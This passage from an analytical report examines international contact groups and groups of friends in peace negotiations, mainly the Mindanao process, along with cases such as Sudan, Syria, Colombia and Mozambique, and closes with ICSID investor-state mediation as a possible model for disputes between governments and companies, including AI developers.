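The panels turned down two local initiatives that also asked to join, the Mindanao Contact Group and the Women's Peace Table. They had no objection to civil society taking part, but they could not easily decide which local organisations to invite and by what criteria, and the MILF wanted to keep the group international. Three local NGOs did get formal places on the monitoring team, in a new unit for the protection of civilians.

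The eight members put in very different amounts of work. The fullest comparison is the Democratic Progress Institute's *International Contact Group for the Southern Philippines Peace Process* (2014), a briefing from a London charity. Much of its general description repeats the Conciliation Resources paper almost word for word, but it adds details about individual members. The table draws on both:

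| Member | What it contributed | How steadily it took part |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Aid to the region of over 12 billion yen, mainly for infrastructure and development | Active in and around the talks |
| Saudi Arabia | Mostly its name | Its Manila embassy never joined a group meeting, and a delegate sometimes came to the talks for a few hours |
| Türkiye | A Muslim state's presence | A delegate at most rounds |
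| United Kingdom | Lessons and experts from Northern Ireland, and more aid | Active in and around the talks |
| Asia Foundation | Knowledge of local government and long-standing contacts in Mindanao | Regular |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Prominent outside figures to advise on sharing power and wealth | Kept the group's record of the talks |
| Conciliation Resources | Analysis of drafts, papers on policing and the transition | Regular |
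| Muhammadiyah | Experience of running schools and health services | Never missed a round, but had little staff or money |

The parties had wanted Muslim as well as Western participants, and Saudi Arabia's membership may have served that purpose even when it did not attend. Still, the group had eight members on paper but closer to six or seven in practice. Unlike Saudi Arabia, Muhammadiyah was fully committed, but it lacked the means to do much between rounds.

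### How the group worked

Between December 2009 and October 2012, the parties held more than sixteen rounds of talks in a Kuala Lumpur hotel, about one every two months. A round usually lasted three or four days. Before each one, the contact group's members met in Manila to compare what they knew and what they expected. During the talks they took notes and spoke only when a party or the facilitator asked them to comment. Afterwards each party's panel briefed them separately, giving its own account of the meeting.

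The group's members did not see everything, because the facilitator could call a closed session, known as a "1+1", with the head of each panel and one colleague. When talks stalled, members would meet the facilitator and then go back and forth between the panels looking for common ground. Occasionally one or both parties asked them to draft documents, such as the terms of reference for a body that would carry out part of the eventual agreement.

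Members did most of their work between rounds, generally individually. Diplomats talked to legislators in Manila and to governors and mayors from Mindanao, to hear their worries and argue for the negotiations. This was sensible because people outside the talks had blocked the last deal in 2008. The NGOs ran dialogues between communities, paid for panel nominees to attend courses on topics such as reintegrating fighters, and brought in people who had negotiated elsewhere.

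The group had no chair or secretariat. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue volunteered to keep the official record and became the main contact with the facilitator, which gave it an informal lead. Conciliation Resources thinks this loose structure helped, because nobody had to compete for rank and members could divide the work by expertise. It also admits that two NGOs occasionally ran similar activities with the same local partner, and that there was some competition for money because every member had to raise its own funds.

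The group depended heavily on particular people. Embassies rotate their staff every few years, and each new diplomat had to win the parties' trust. The government changed in June 2010 and the facilitator in April 2011, so the members also had to prove their usefulness to people who had not invited them. Conciliation Resources concludes that delegates' attitudes and personalities mattered more than the institutions that sent them.

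### The deadlock of 23 August 2011

The group's best-documented intervention took place in a Kuala Lumpur hotel in August 2011. Carolyn Arguillas described it hour by hour in *How the ICG helped save the day for the peace process* (2011), a report for MindaNews, a news service in Mindanao. She was waiting in the foyer, so she saw who went where but did not hear their private discussions.

The mood beforehand was good. On 4 August President Benigno Aquino, Arroyo's successor, had met Murad in Japan, and the two had agreed to speed up the talks. The MILF had submitted its draft settlement in February, and the government had now answered with its own proposal. At the session on 23 August the MILF panel rejected that proposal. Marvic Leonen, who led the government panel, replied, "we reject your rejection." The meeting ended at 11.45, a day early and without the usual joint statement. Leonen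 left scowling and took his whole delegation with him, including two generals.

The facilitator told Arguillas that the meeting had adjourned and that the MILF would take the government's proposal to its Central Committee. There was no date for another round. Iqbal, who headed the MILF panel, and his colleague Michael Mastura said the two proposals were as far apart as "heaven and earth".

Both panels were staying at other hotels and could have left, but members of the contact group persuaded them to remain in the building. At one o'clock five members walked to the restaurant where the government panel had gone. Two were diplomats, from the British and Japanese embassies, and three represented NGOs: Emma Leslie of Conciliation Resources, Rood of the Asia Foundation and David Gorman of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. For about the next hour, members went back and forth between the restaurant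 and the boardroom where the MILF was waiting.

At 2.20 each panel head and one colleague sat down with the Malaysian facilitator. A member of the contact group waited nearby, and the two delegations had started telling jokes in the foyer. The closed meeting lasted 73 minutes. It produced no joint statement and no new date, and neither side changed its position on the substance.

It did produce a shared understanding of what each side had meant that morning. Iqbal explained that his panel was rejecting the proposal at its own level and would recommend that the Central Committee do the same, but that the committee could overrule the panel. Leonen could therefore tell reporters that the proposal was still on the table, and he pointed out that the MILF had not handed the document back. At 11.45 it had looked as if the MILF had rejected the government's offer outright and the government panel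 had walked out in anger. By late afternoon the MILF had an offer to consider at home, and neither panel had to announce that the talks had collapsed.

The group kept the two delegations in a hotel for a few hours and helped them clear up an ambiguous word. It proposed no terms and did not need to know either side's secret limits. This was modest mediation, but without it, two angry delegations could have flown home to explain themselves to a president and a guerrilla command. Iqbal told Arguillas the next day that the group had done its job "exceptionally well".

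Arguillas also notes that the effort succeeded because both panels were willing to return. It did not resolve the underlying disagreement, however. According to Conciliation Resources, the impasse over the drafts lasted from August to November 2011, and members shuttled between the panels throughout. In October the MILF attacked government troops and the air force bombed its positions. The parties did not sign a list of ten principles until April 2012. The principles included a new autonomous entity to replace the existing Muslim region. The framework agreement followed in October 2012.

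### The case for joining states with NGOs

The August episode shows some of the advantages of a mixed group, whose state and NGO members reached different people and had different strengths. A country that funds roads and clinics in Mindanao can expect people to respond when it contacts them, while NGOs can try out ideas that a foreign ministry would have to clear first. Iqbal later told Whitfield's readers that "Governments are so very restrained," and his movement was more at ease with the NGOs.

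In June 2012 the four NGOs went to Camp Darapanan, the MILF's headquarters, without the diplomats and met Murad and members of his Central Committee. Conciliation Resources reported that this was the first face-to-face meeting between members of the contact group and the movement's leadership. The MILF had asked for the meeting, and the NGOs had told the government beforehand. The visit was useful because the Central Committee had the final say over any agreement, and until then the contact group had dealt only with the negotiators the committee sent to Kuala Lumpur.

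Rood also describes how the members benefit each other. An NGO gains access and standing from sitting officially beside governments. Diplomats hear from many organisations and struggle to tell which ones matter, so regular contact with four well-informed NGOs reduces what he calls "white noise". The parties saw another advantage in adding NGOs to the monitoring team. Governments had withdrawn their monitors when fighting resumed in 2008, and Rood says NGOs might stay to protect civilians if states left again.

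However, mixed membership made confidentiality harder. In *Peace in Action*, a Conciliation Resources podcast recorded in 2025, the organisation's regional director, Ciaran O'Toole, describes an "inherent tension" between the parties, who want their exchanges kept private, and local partners, who want the details. He keeps explaining to those partners what stage the process has reached and why he can't tell them more. In the same conversation, Iona Jalijali of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, who had earlier run the government panel's secretariat, calls the negotiation "primarily an elite process" despite its reputation for openness. The NGOs could convey views from Mindanao to the negotiators, but they were not elected to speak for anyone there.

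The NGOs' independence from governments also had limits. Rood took part with support from a partnership between the Asia Foundation and Britain's Department for International Development, and Conciliation Resources had a similar partnership, so two of the four NGOs had funding ties to a state member of the group. The European Union supported the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's work on Mindanao, even though the parties had kept the EU itself out. There is no evidence that donors steered what the NGOs did in the talks, but a party that accepts an NGO because it isn't a foreign state would want to know who funds it.

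Combining states and civil society also suited the Philippines unusually well. Hofmann traces a "culture of consultation" to the early 1990s, when the government of Fidel Ramos consulted communities about peace talks. NGOs had monitored ceasefires for years, and both sides knew them. Rood and Conciliation Resources both had reason to promote the model, but they warned against copying it elsewhere without a similar history.

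### How much the group contributed

Malaysia and the ceasefire monitors have strong claims to credit for the agreements of 2012 and 2014. Malaysia hosted and chaired the talks throughout, and its facilitator, not the contact group, ran the closed meeting that ended the walkout in 2011. The monitors helped keep incidents on the ground from wrecking the talks. When the framework agreement came out in October 2012, Switzerland's foreign ministry thanked Malaysia, the contact group and the monitoring team together (MindaNews, 2012), but diplomatic thanks are weak evidence of how much each contributed.

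The order of events narrows the possible explanations slightly. Malaysia had been facilitating since 2001 and the monitors had been there since 2004, yet the 2008 deal still collapsed. They may have been necessary for the later success, but they can't by themselves explain why the parties succeeded in 2012 after failing in 2008. The two changes in between were the contact group, which began work in December 2009, and Aquino's presidency, which began in mid-2010.

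Aquino probably contributed more than the contact group did. The group was present for half a year under Arroyo without a settlement, whereas the parties reached the framework agreement in a little over two years under Aquino. He took the political risk of meeting Murad in person, and VERA Files' *Pres Aquino meets with MILF chair Murad* (2011) records their shared aim of reaching an agreement early enough to carry it out before his term ended in 2016. That deadline gave both panels a reason to return to the boardroom nineteen days later. A president indifferent to the talks might have let them lapse, and a handful of diplomats and NGO staff could not have done much about it.

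These causes are not independent, however. Aquino inherited a negotiation that was under way partly because the creation of the contact group had brought the MILF back to the talks. He met Murad in Japan, which was a member of the group. Giving each cause a percentage would therefore be false precision.

Independent writers are more cautious than the members, but they had less information. Hofmann thought in 2011 that the group might make a decisive difference in a deadlock. She also warned that the confidentiality of the talks made it nearly impossible to find out how often the parties consulted the group or what became of its advice. Discreet intermediaries are generally hard to assess for this reason, since the secrets they keep limit what outsiders can verify about their work.

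*Multiparty Mediation in the Southern Philippines Conflict* (Fitrah, 2012), a master's thesis, gives the most sceptical account. It compares the contact group and Malaysia with the committee of Islamic states that had mediated the 1996 agreement with the older rebel movement. That committee had leverage because it had given the rebels international recognition and could press them to settle for autonomy, and because some of its members had influence over the Philippines' oil supply. Fitrah argues that Malaysia and the contact group had low standing with both parties, could do little more than help them communicate, and lacked the influence to push them to an agreement quickly.

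The parties signed their framework agreement a few months after she wrote. That counts against her pessimism about the timing but not against her description of the group, because parties that want an agreement can reach one quickly with or without outside pressure. Judging by the statistics on mediation in general, a group that only facilitates should produce fewer signed agreements than one that can threaten and reward. A facilitating group was enough in Mindanao, where the president was willing and the movement was prepared to accept autonomy.

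Whitfield credits the group with solving problems and supplying technical expertise in the talks that led to both agreements. She discloses in her study that she advises the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and is an associate of Conciliation Resources, and she relies partly on the latter's paper. The panel heads' praise, which Conciliation Resources published, is also friendly testimony, but it is stronger evidence than a member's own praise. Miriam Coronel Ferrer, who succeeded Leonen as head of the government panel, thought the members helped most by shuttling between the sides and clarifying issues at difficult moments. Her account matches what Arguillas saw from the foyer in August 2011.

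The NGOs would probably have continued some of their work without a formal group. Between 2005 and 2007 Conciliation Resources had already held talks between the president's peace office and the MILF panel, and in 2008 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue brought in constitutional lawyers after the court's first order. The group added regular attendance at the talks and a recognised right to step in.

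There is fairly good evidence that the group's creation helped restart formal talks in 2009, as both panel heads wrote at the time, and that its members kept a walkout from becoming a breakdown in 2011. There is much less evidence that they shaped the main terms of the settlement. They commented on texts and drafted some terms of reference, but neither Hofmann nor Conciliation Resources traces any major provision of the 2012 agreement to the group.

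### The group and the peace in 2026

The government and the MILF signed the final deal, the Comprehensive Agreement on the Bangsamoro, on 27 March 2014. (Bangsamoro is the name for the Moro people and their homeland.) It led to a new autonomous region. The agreement that set up the contact group had provided for it to continue into the implementation phase, but the group became less important. When O'Toole started work in the Philippines in 2018, there was a sense that the group's work was over. The Asia Foundation had moved to a separate body that monitors the 2014 agreement.

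Relations between the parties worsened as they carried out the agreement, and parts of it stalled. In about 2023 both sides asked the group to become active again, O'Toole says, with Conciliation Resources and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue doing most of the work. The two organisations first helped each party understand why the other found it hard to work with. Later they brought the parties together to describe where they wanted every part of the agreement, from disarmament to amnesty, to stand in about 2028, and then to work backwards to the next steps. The group's formal mandate had not changed, and Malaysia remained the facilitator. Funding had become scarce, Jalijali adds, both for the group's kind of work and for the local organisations.

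The two sides are still carrying out the peace agreement through negotiation. The region elected its first parliament on 14 September 2026. The party of Abdulraof Macacua, the interim chief minister, won 31 of the 80 seats, and the party that the MILF backs won 30 (Daily Tribune, *MILF peace deal awaits Marcos-Murad meeting*, 2026). The two panels met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 September, with Malaysia again facilitating, and approved work on a new roadmap (Yeni Şafak, *Philippines, Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirm KL peace commitments after Bangsamoro elections*, 2026). At that meeting Iqbal alleged widespread vote-buying and election violence that had killed five people. The new regional government took office at the end of October (Broomby, *A new political era in the Southern Philippines*, 2026).

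Disarmament is the largest unfinished task. By July 2024, 26,145 of the 40,000 MILF fighters covered by the agreement had disarmed, according to *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026), a Philippine Star report. In 2025 the MILF postponed the last phase, which covers about 14,000 more, saying the government had not delivered the promised help to those who had already disarmed. The government disputes this and points to cash payments, health insurance and training.

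Politics has made the dispute worse. In 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced Murad as interim chief minister with Macacua, a former MILF commander, and in June 2026 the MILF removed Macacua as its military chief. The parties have also not signed the exit agreement, which would formally close the process. Yasmira Moner, a political scientist in Mindanao, warned in the Daily Tribune's *Murad awaits Marcos response on unfinished Bangsamoro peace process* (2026) that an unfinished and unsigned process "can be erased". Murad had asked for a meeting with Marcos on 1 October, and the president met MILF leaders in early November (Guay, 2026, *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM*). A coalition of ten local organisations wants the exit agreement signed by 23 December, and Marcos leaves office in June 2028.

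## Where groups were refused, reduced or divided, 1992 to 2025

The outside states involved in the El Salvador and Mindanao conflicts mostly wanted a settlement, or at least had little reason to prevent one. In other conflicts, some outside states cared more about which side won, or about their relations with a powerful neighbour. An intermediary group of such states may achieve very little, and in some cases the parties or their mediator have done better without one.

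### Members who took the parties' sides

Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and its leaders wanted independence. In 1993, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a group of friends for the UN's peace efforts there. The four Western members rejected Abkhaz secession, while Russia leaned toward supporting it, so the group was divided over Abkhazia's status much as the parties were.

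A friend of one side will only give that side bad news if it wants a settlement more than it wants that side to win, so including a friend of each side does not guarantee a balanced group. Whitfield writes in her handbook that Georgian officials welcomed the Western members, whose firm opposition to secession ended any chance that the group would be impartial. Georgia had the right to put its case to the UN, but the Abkhaz, as a non-state party, did not. Russia tightly controlled the diplomacy and had a veto in the Security Council.

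Most of the members were also in no hurry, because there was a ceasefire and the stalemate did little harm to their own trade or security, although refugees could not go home. For years they were content to stop the situation from getting worse. Russia's invasion of Georgia in August 2008 ended both the group and the UN-led process.

The group for Western Sahara has lasted much longer. Morocco has occupied the territory since 1975, and the Polisario movement demands self-determination for its people. The United States set up the Friends of Western Sahara in the early 1990s, with France, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom as the other long-term members. Several of them, France above all, supported Morocco's positions. The group controlled the drafting of Security Council texts on the conflict but gave little help to the UN envoys trying to resolve it. Its age is also a problem, because diplomats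 inherit their seats as a routine assignment and do not expect anything to change.

These two groups gave France and Russia an accepted place at the centre of the process, from which they could stop it from advancing. This does not show that the groups made matters worse, since both states would have had their vetoes and preferences without them.

In Tajikistan, another former Soviet republic, an informal group by contrast brought together the states observing talks between the government and the opposition, and the parties reached an agreement in 1997. Whitfield attributes the agreement largely to the countries of the region having come to want a peaceful settlement.

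### Colombia's choice to do without a group

Colombia had tried groups of friends before the talks with the FARC that led to the 2016 peace agreement. During an earlier attempt in 2002, the government assumed that the ambassadors in the group would serve the government's interest in defeating the guerrillas. Norway, Spain and Switzerland were friends of a separate process with the National Liberation Army (ELN), and the government accused some of their representatives of favouring terrorists. Friends that talked seriously to the guerrillas therefore risked losing the government's trust.

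For the new talks in Havana, the Colombian government and the FARC gave each outside state a specific role. Cuba and Norway, the guarantors, were present throughout. Chile and Venezuela, the accompanying states, usually came only for the closing sessions. Cuba had old ties to the FARC, and both the Colombian government and the United States trusted Norway. The guarantors handled logistics, helped the negotiators improve their skills and sometimes mediated when the talks ran into trouble.

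According to Whitfield's 2025 study, the government concluded that a group was unnecessary and might make its foreign partners harder to manage. A government can ask Norway for one thing and Chile for another, but once those states form a group, they may also want to agree on a common position and press it on the parties. Whitfield's source is a 2024 interview with Sergio Jaramillo, one of the government's former negotiators, so this is one side's explanation, given years after the event.

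In Colombia, two trusted states provided the services that a group would have offered. Both were always present, and each had good relations with at least one party. The government avoided a collective body with opinions of its own.

The talks with the ELN had a similar design and failed, which is a reason to doubt that the design produced the agreement with the FARC. The ELN talks resumed in late 2022 with guarantors, permanent "accompaniers" and a supporting group of four European states. The four states wanted a larger political role than the parties and guarantors thought there was room for, the sort of complication the government had hoped to avoid with the FARC. From late 2023 only one of the four attended each round. The talks broke down in early 2025, after an ELN offensive against other armed groups near the Venezuelan border led to at least 80 deaths and drove more than 55,000 people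 from their homes.

Mediators have turned down groups too. When Norway facilitated talks in Sri Lanka in the early 2000s, it gave priority to its relationship with India and decided against forming a group of friends. During the UN's work on Cyprus between 1999 and 2004, Secretary-General Kofi Annan publicly thanked his "Friends" but never said who they were, out of consideration for other states that were helping.

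Whether a group of friends is advisable can change during a conflict, as it did in East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. Francesc Vendrell, a senior UN official, worked on talks between Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power. For years he resisted proposals for such a group because he feared that powerful states would side with Indonesia and press Portugal to abandon East Timor. In 1999 Indonesia changed its policy and opened the way to a vote on the territory's future, and Vendrell then recommended a small group.

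### Two lists of names: Mozambique and Venezuela

In Mozambique, the ruling party, FRELIMO, and the opposition movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in 1992 but never fully carried it out, and they clashed again in the 2010s. By 2016 the talks included about fourteen international actors, chosen by the parties, and twelve Mozambican representatives on a joint committee. Chester Crocker, the former US diplomat who had led the Namibia negotiations and was involved in the early stages in Mozambique, suggested to Whitfield that this unwieldy structure was one reason the leaders wanted something simpler.

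In December 2016 President Filipe Nyusi and RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, began negotiating directly. A small team helped them, made up of Swiss ambassador Mirko Manzoni, one Mozambican mediator and some mediators from non-governmental organisations. Manzoni also proposed a contact group. The government wanted two or three countries in it, and RENAMO proposed twenty-one. The two leaders settled on seven members: the ambassadors of Botswana, China, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

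This contact group was manageable partly because states outside it had other ways to take part. Botswana's membership linked the mediators to an informal circle of African ambassadors in the capital. In 2020 a separate group, chaired by Canada, brought together all the donors to the process, so they could be consulted about their funding without joining the political discussions. Manzoni chaired the contact group throughout, and Whitfield thinks it was largely because of him that it worked much like some earlier groups of friends.

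The parties signed the Maputo Accord in August 2019, and the programme to disarm about 5,200 former fighters finished in mid-2023. Reducing the number of outsiders probably made the talks easier to run, but a small group might have accomplished little in less favourable conditions. Both leaders were committed to the process, the number of fighters was small, and in Manzoni's words there was "no international opposition to peace in Mozambique".

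Venezuela's government and opposition also wanted different members, and they never agreed. In 2019 the United States and about sixty other countries recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, while Russia, China, Iran, Türkiye and Cuba were among those backing President Nicolás Maduro. European and Latin American states formed a contact group that year, but the government considered it biased.

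When talks facilitated by Norway resumed in Mexico City in August 2021, the two sides agreed in writing that Norway would invite countries to join a group of friends. Each side then proposed its own allies, other states lobbied for a place, and the parties eventually dropped the idea.

The Venezuelan group probably failed because its possible members disagreed about who was president. Partisan lists alone cannot explain the failure, since Mozambique's parties also started with very different lists. FRELIMO could accept a country from RENAMO's list there without admitting a state that wanted FRELIMO out of power. The parties in Mindanao kept out the countries that either side distrusted most, but a similar rule in Venezuela would have excluded many of the states with any influence.

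The lack of a group did not prevent a deal. The United States could offer relief from its own sanctions, and its direct talks with Maduro's government in Qatar helped lead to an agreement on electoral reforms in October 2023. The next day, Washington announced that it would lift some of the sanctions. Maduro did not keep his commitments, and the United States reimposed some sanctions in April 2024. That July he claimed to have won an election that he had lost, according to voting records collected by the opposition. A group might have helped monitor the agreement, but states that disagreed about who was president would have found it hard to decide together whether Maduro had violated it.

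### Too many members in Syria, too many groups in Sudan

In 2012 Kofi Annan, the UN and Arab League envoy, made the first serious attempt to gather the outside powers in Syria's civil war. His action group of major powers and regional states left out two of the most important, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The United States and the United Kingdom blocked Iran, which supported the Syrian government, and this led to Saudi Arabia's exclusion as well. The group agreed on principles for a political transition, but Russia and China vetoed a resolution based on them, and Annan resigned.

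In October 2015, the American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, agreed to try again with a group that included both Iran and Saudi Arabia. They meant to keep it small, but other states and organisations pressed to join, and the International Syria Support Group and its ceasefire task force ended up with twenty-seven members. In 2016 a smaller set began meeting separately as a kind of core group.

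The effort collapsed during the change of US administration, after government forces had retaken Aleppo and Western and Arab states had gradually abandoned the opposition. Twenty-seven members is too many for frank bargaining, but the bigger problem was probably that they supported opposite sides in the war. Russia had sent forces to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power. Even when the United States and Russia negotiated only with each other, they could not make an agreement last.

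The outside powers then split into rival groups. From January 2017, Russia, Iran and Türkiye held a series of meetings, the first in Astana, Kazakhstan, while Western and some Arab states met as the Small Group on Syria. Both groups claimed to be carrying out the same Security Council resolution. The UN envoy had to deal with both as well as the Syrian parties. At one point the UN urged the two groups to merge, but they did not.

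That resolution, from December 2015, had also excluded the al-Nusra Front, an armed group linked to al-Qaida, from any ceasefire and so from the political process. The outside powers argued at length over the years about which states should take part in the talks, but al-Nusra's successor, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, had no place in them. It led the offensive that overthrew Assad in December 2024.

Sudan had several groups at once. After the fall of President Omar al-Bashir in 2019, at least four bodies tried to help the country move to civilian rule:

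| Group | Members | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Troika | Norway, United Kingdom, United States | Regional powers had become more assertive, and Western influence had declined |
| Friends of Sudan | Western, Gulf and African states, with the UN and international lenders | After its first meetings, its core group had no African state or organisation |
| Quad | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates (UAE), United Kingdom, United States | The members had other priorities, including the war in Yemen |
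| Trilateral Mechanism | African Union, UN mission, and IGAD, a bloc of East African states | The UN and the African Union distrusted each other and had very unequal resources |

The outside governments publicly supported the transition, but one official told Whitfield that regional partners kept their ties to Sudan's two military leaders "in their back pocket". In December 2022 the military signed an agreement with more than fifty political and civil society groups, but important protest groups refused to join. The mediators organised workshops on the remaining issues and relied on assurances that the army and its rival, the Rapid Support Forces, would settle how to merge. Norway's ambassador and others later saw a degree of "wishful thinking" in this. On 15 April 2023 the two forces went to war in Khartoum.

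The war brought in more mediators. The United States and Saudi Arabia hosted talks in Jeddah, the African Union and IGAD each produced a roadmap, and Egypt convened Sudan's neighbours. A retreat in July 2024 to coordinate the mediators had thirty-two participants. The following month, talks in Geneva created another international group, concerned mainly with humanitarian access, but the army did not attend. The number of separate talks made it easy for the warring parties to choose whichever forum suited them.

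On the second anniversary of Sudan's war, the United Kingdom tried to bring the most influential states together at a conference in London. According to *Arab proxy war in Sudan laid bare as London summit fails*, a report by Africa Confidential, British diplomats wanted a contact group in which Egypt and Saudi Arabia would press the army and the UAE would press the RSF. The United States had pressed its ally in El Salvador in much the same way.

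Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could not agree on a communiqué at the London conference on Sudan. allAfrica's *London Conference Puts Paralysed Sudan Peace Efforts on Display* traces the breakdown to one sentence. Egypt and Saudi Arabia wanted the sentence to call for respect for state institutions, which implied support for the army and its government, and the UAE refused. The UAE preferred a reference to civilian governance, according to *London Conference on Sudan*, an analysis from the French research institute IRIS.

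The five hosts (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the African Union and the European Union) had to issue a statement in their own names. The UK government's *London Sudan Conference, 15 April 2025* (2025) gives the text. The hosts announced no contact group and left the next steps to "revived existing groupings". They also said that the participants reject outside interference that prolongs the fighting, even though Whitfield names several participants among the states drawn into the war. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

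The London plan needed Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE because they had influence over the two armies. If those states had been willing to use that influence to end the war, they could probably have agreed on the wording of a sentence. Creating a contact group would not have given them a reason to use their influence that way.

### When to form a group, and when not to

Whitfield advises against a group when outside actors fundamentally disagree about how the conflict should end and will put their own interests, or those of their proxies, first. She also advises against one when the likely members are rivals who mainly want to show their own importance. Even a united group has risks. If Western states dominate it, local people may see it as colonial, and members who all think alike may miss what is happening in the country, as they did in Sudan before April 2023. Running a group also takes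 time that a mediator could spend with the parties.

Before forming a group, she suggests, its organisers should be able to answer questions such as these:

- What should the group achieve, and why would ordinary diplomacy achieve less?
- Who needs to be in it, and what would each member contribute?
- Are those members willing to work together constructively?
- What would it cost politically to leave others out?
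- Do the parties consent, and will other people affected by the conflict regard the group as legitimate?

The question about willingness is the hardest to answer in advance, because few governments admit that they would rather see one side win. A more practical test, based on the handbook's advice on assessing outside states, is for a mediator to find out who arms and trades with each party and what else a state wants from the relationship. In Sudan, a mediator would have learned more from those answers than from the supportive statements.

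The handbook also recommends that mediators generally leave out any state that has an overriding strategic interest in the outcome or uses one of the parties as its proxy. This is sensible, but such a state may be the only one with real influence over that party. El Salvador's mediator was fortunate that Mexico could press the guerrillas without needing them to win. Where no state is in that position, Whitfield recommends intensive talks with the outside powers one at a time, if necessary before any direct dealings with the parties. A group can be formed later if those talks succeed.

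States can cooperate on a limited shared aim even when they are rivals elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, China, Russia and the United States worked together surprisingly well on Afghanistan because all three wanted an orderly American withdrawal. They did not get one, because the Taliban took Kabul before the withdrawal was complete.

When many states expect a place, Whitfield suggests a small core inside a larger group. In East Timor, five states did the confidential work within a wider group of more than twenty. She also cites the Friends of Sudan, but that example is weak because the core group left out the Africans and the transition ended in a coup and then a war.

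### The limits of the historical evidence

Informal groups leave few records. Some write down their terms of reference or issue an occasional statement, while others leave no public trace. Whitfield's 2025 study therefore relies heavily on interviews with about seventy-five current and former officials and experts, in addition to more than two hundred for her earlier work. Many of the recent interviewees spoke on background, so readers cannot check who said what. People who took part in a group may exaggerate its importance, and hindsight affects their accounts of failure. The Norwegian ambassador, for instance, gave his interview six months after the war in Sudan began.

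The groups are difficult to count. Whitfield calls her own classification a best attempt, because groups change function over time and it is often unclear when one has stopped working.

A more serious difficulty is that groups may form where peace is already likely, a selection problem that also affects the statistics on mediation. According to the handbook, groups of friends have worked on some conflicts that were easier than most to settle, such as those in Central America, and rarely during the most violent phase of a war. They have also worked on conflicts that were very hard to settle, including Cyprus and Georgia. Whitfield thinks that whether a group forms depends less on the conflict itself than on the interests of outside states and the efforts of a few individuals. But outside states that want the same thing will find it easier both to form a group and to help end the war, so groups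 and peace agreements would tend to appear together even if the groups contributed nothing.

Colombia and Mozambique both had neighbours that favoured peace. Mozambique had a contact group and Colombia's talks with the FARC did not, but both countries reached agreements. Syria and Sudan had many groups, but outside powers backed opposing sides and no settlement followed. In these four cases, agreement among outsiders predicts the result better than whether a group existed. But four cases are too few to settle the question, and a well-run group may help its members to agree.

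Selection can also make groups look less effective than they are. Whitfield warns mediators not to form a group merely because they cannot think of anything else to do. Some have presumably been tempted to, and groups formed for that reason would mostly fail.

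## When one party is a company: investment disputes, human rights and online extremism, 2000 to 2025

Peace talks are only a rough guide to how outsiders could help a government negotiate with a company. A company has no fighters to disarm and wants no share of political power, and it can usually survive a failed negotiation. But since 2000, governments have used several non-binding arrangements with companies, covering disputes over foreign investments, complaints about multinationals, security at mines and oilfields, and terrorist content online. None of these is an intermediary group in the full sense. Investment mediation takes place between a government and a company but usually has only one mediator, while the schemes for mines and online content bring many governments, companies and organisations together without an intermediary.

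### Mediation between investors and states

When a government cancels a foreign company's mining licence or raises the tax on its power plant, an investment treaty often allows the company to take the government to binding arbitration, where a tribunal decides whether the government owes damages. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body in Washington, runs many of these cases. It also offers conciliation, in which a commission tries to help the parties agree and then reports on the result.

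ICSID added mediation rules in July 2022 (ICSID 2022). Either side can start a case. If the two have not already agreed to mediate, one side files a request containing an offer to mediate, and ICSID passes the offer to the other side, which has 60 days to accept. If the other side refuses or does not answer, ICSID takes no further action.

If the other party accepts mediation, the parties choose one mediator or two co-mediators, who must be impartial and independent. If they cannot agree within 60 days of registration, either can ask ICSID's Secretary-General to make the appointment. Each party writes a short statement of the issues, and the mediator normally holds a first session within 30 days of receiving the file. At about that time, each party must name someone with authority to settle and describe how it would approve and carry out a settlement. This precaution is useful because negotiators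 can agree to terms that their government cannot deliver, as the Philippine negotiators did in 2008.

The mediator can meet the parties separately but needs a party's permission to repeat what it discloses. The mediator cannot impose terms, and may recommend them only if all the parties ask. Any party can withdraw. Unless the parties decide otherwise or a law requires disclosure, even the fact that they are mediating is confidential. Neither side may use the other's offers or admissions in later proceedings, so if a government mentions a figure in mediation, the company's lawyers should not be able to quote it to a tribunal.

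These rules would not suit every task intermediary groups have performed. A mediator normally may not be a witness in any proceeding about the same dispute, but witnessing was part of the contact group's work in Mindanao. The rules also require impartiality, which excludes the partisan mediator whose warnings Kydd thought most believable. However, the parties split the mediator's fees equally, so the mediator does not depend on donors as the Mindanao NGOs did.

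ICSID's *Overview of a Mediation* states that a company may mediate with its own government, and that neither side needs a link to an ICSID member state. An AI developer could therefore use the mediation rules with its home government or a foreign one, provided that both consented in writing and the dispute related to an investment. A dispute over a data centre would probably qualify, but one over how long to test a model before release might not.

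### Many clauses, few cases

Governments have been quite willing to put mediation into treaties but much less willing to use non-binding procedures. ICSID's *Overview of Investment Treaty Clauses on Mediation* covers nearly 350 clauses that provide for mediation in some form. Yet of the 1,085 arbitration and conciliation cases that ICSID (2026) had registered by the end of 2025, only 15 were conciliations, including just one of the 63 cases registered that year. The total had reached 1,118 cases by June 2026, according to a law firm's summary, HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026).

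The few conciliations have mostly failed. The commission issued a report in 83 per cent of those that have ended, and 80 per cent of the reports recorded that the parties had not agreed. About one conciliation in six therefore ended with a recorded agreement, and a few more may have settled without a report. The Asian Academy of International Law (2020) lists a 1983 conciliation between the oil company Tesoro and Trinidad and Tobago as a success.

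These totals exclude mediations, which outsiders cannot count reliably because the parties can keep them secret. ICSID publicised one in a webinar, *A Recap of an Investment Mediation* (2025), in which speakers for the investors and the state discussed a dispute in Lithuania with its mediator. The announcement describes the outcome as sustainable but gives no terms. Parties are more likely to discuss a mediation in public when it has gone well, so this case is weak evidence about the rest.

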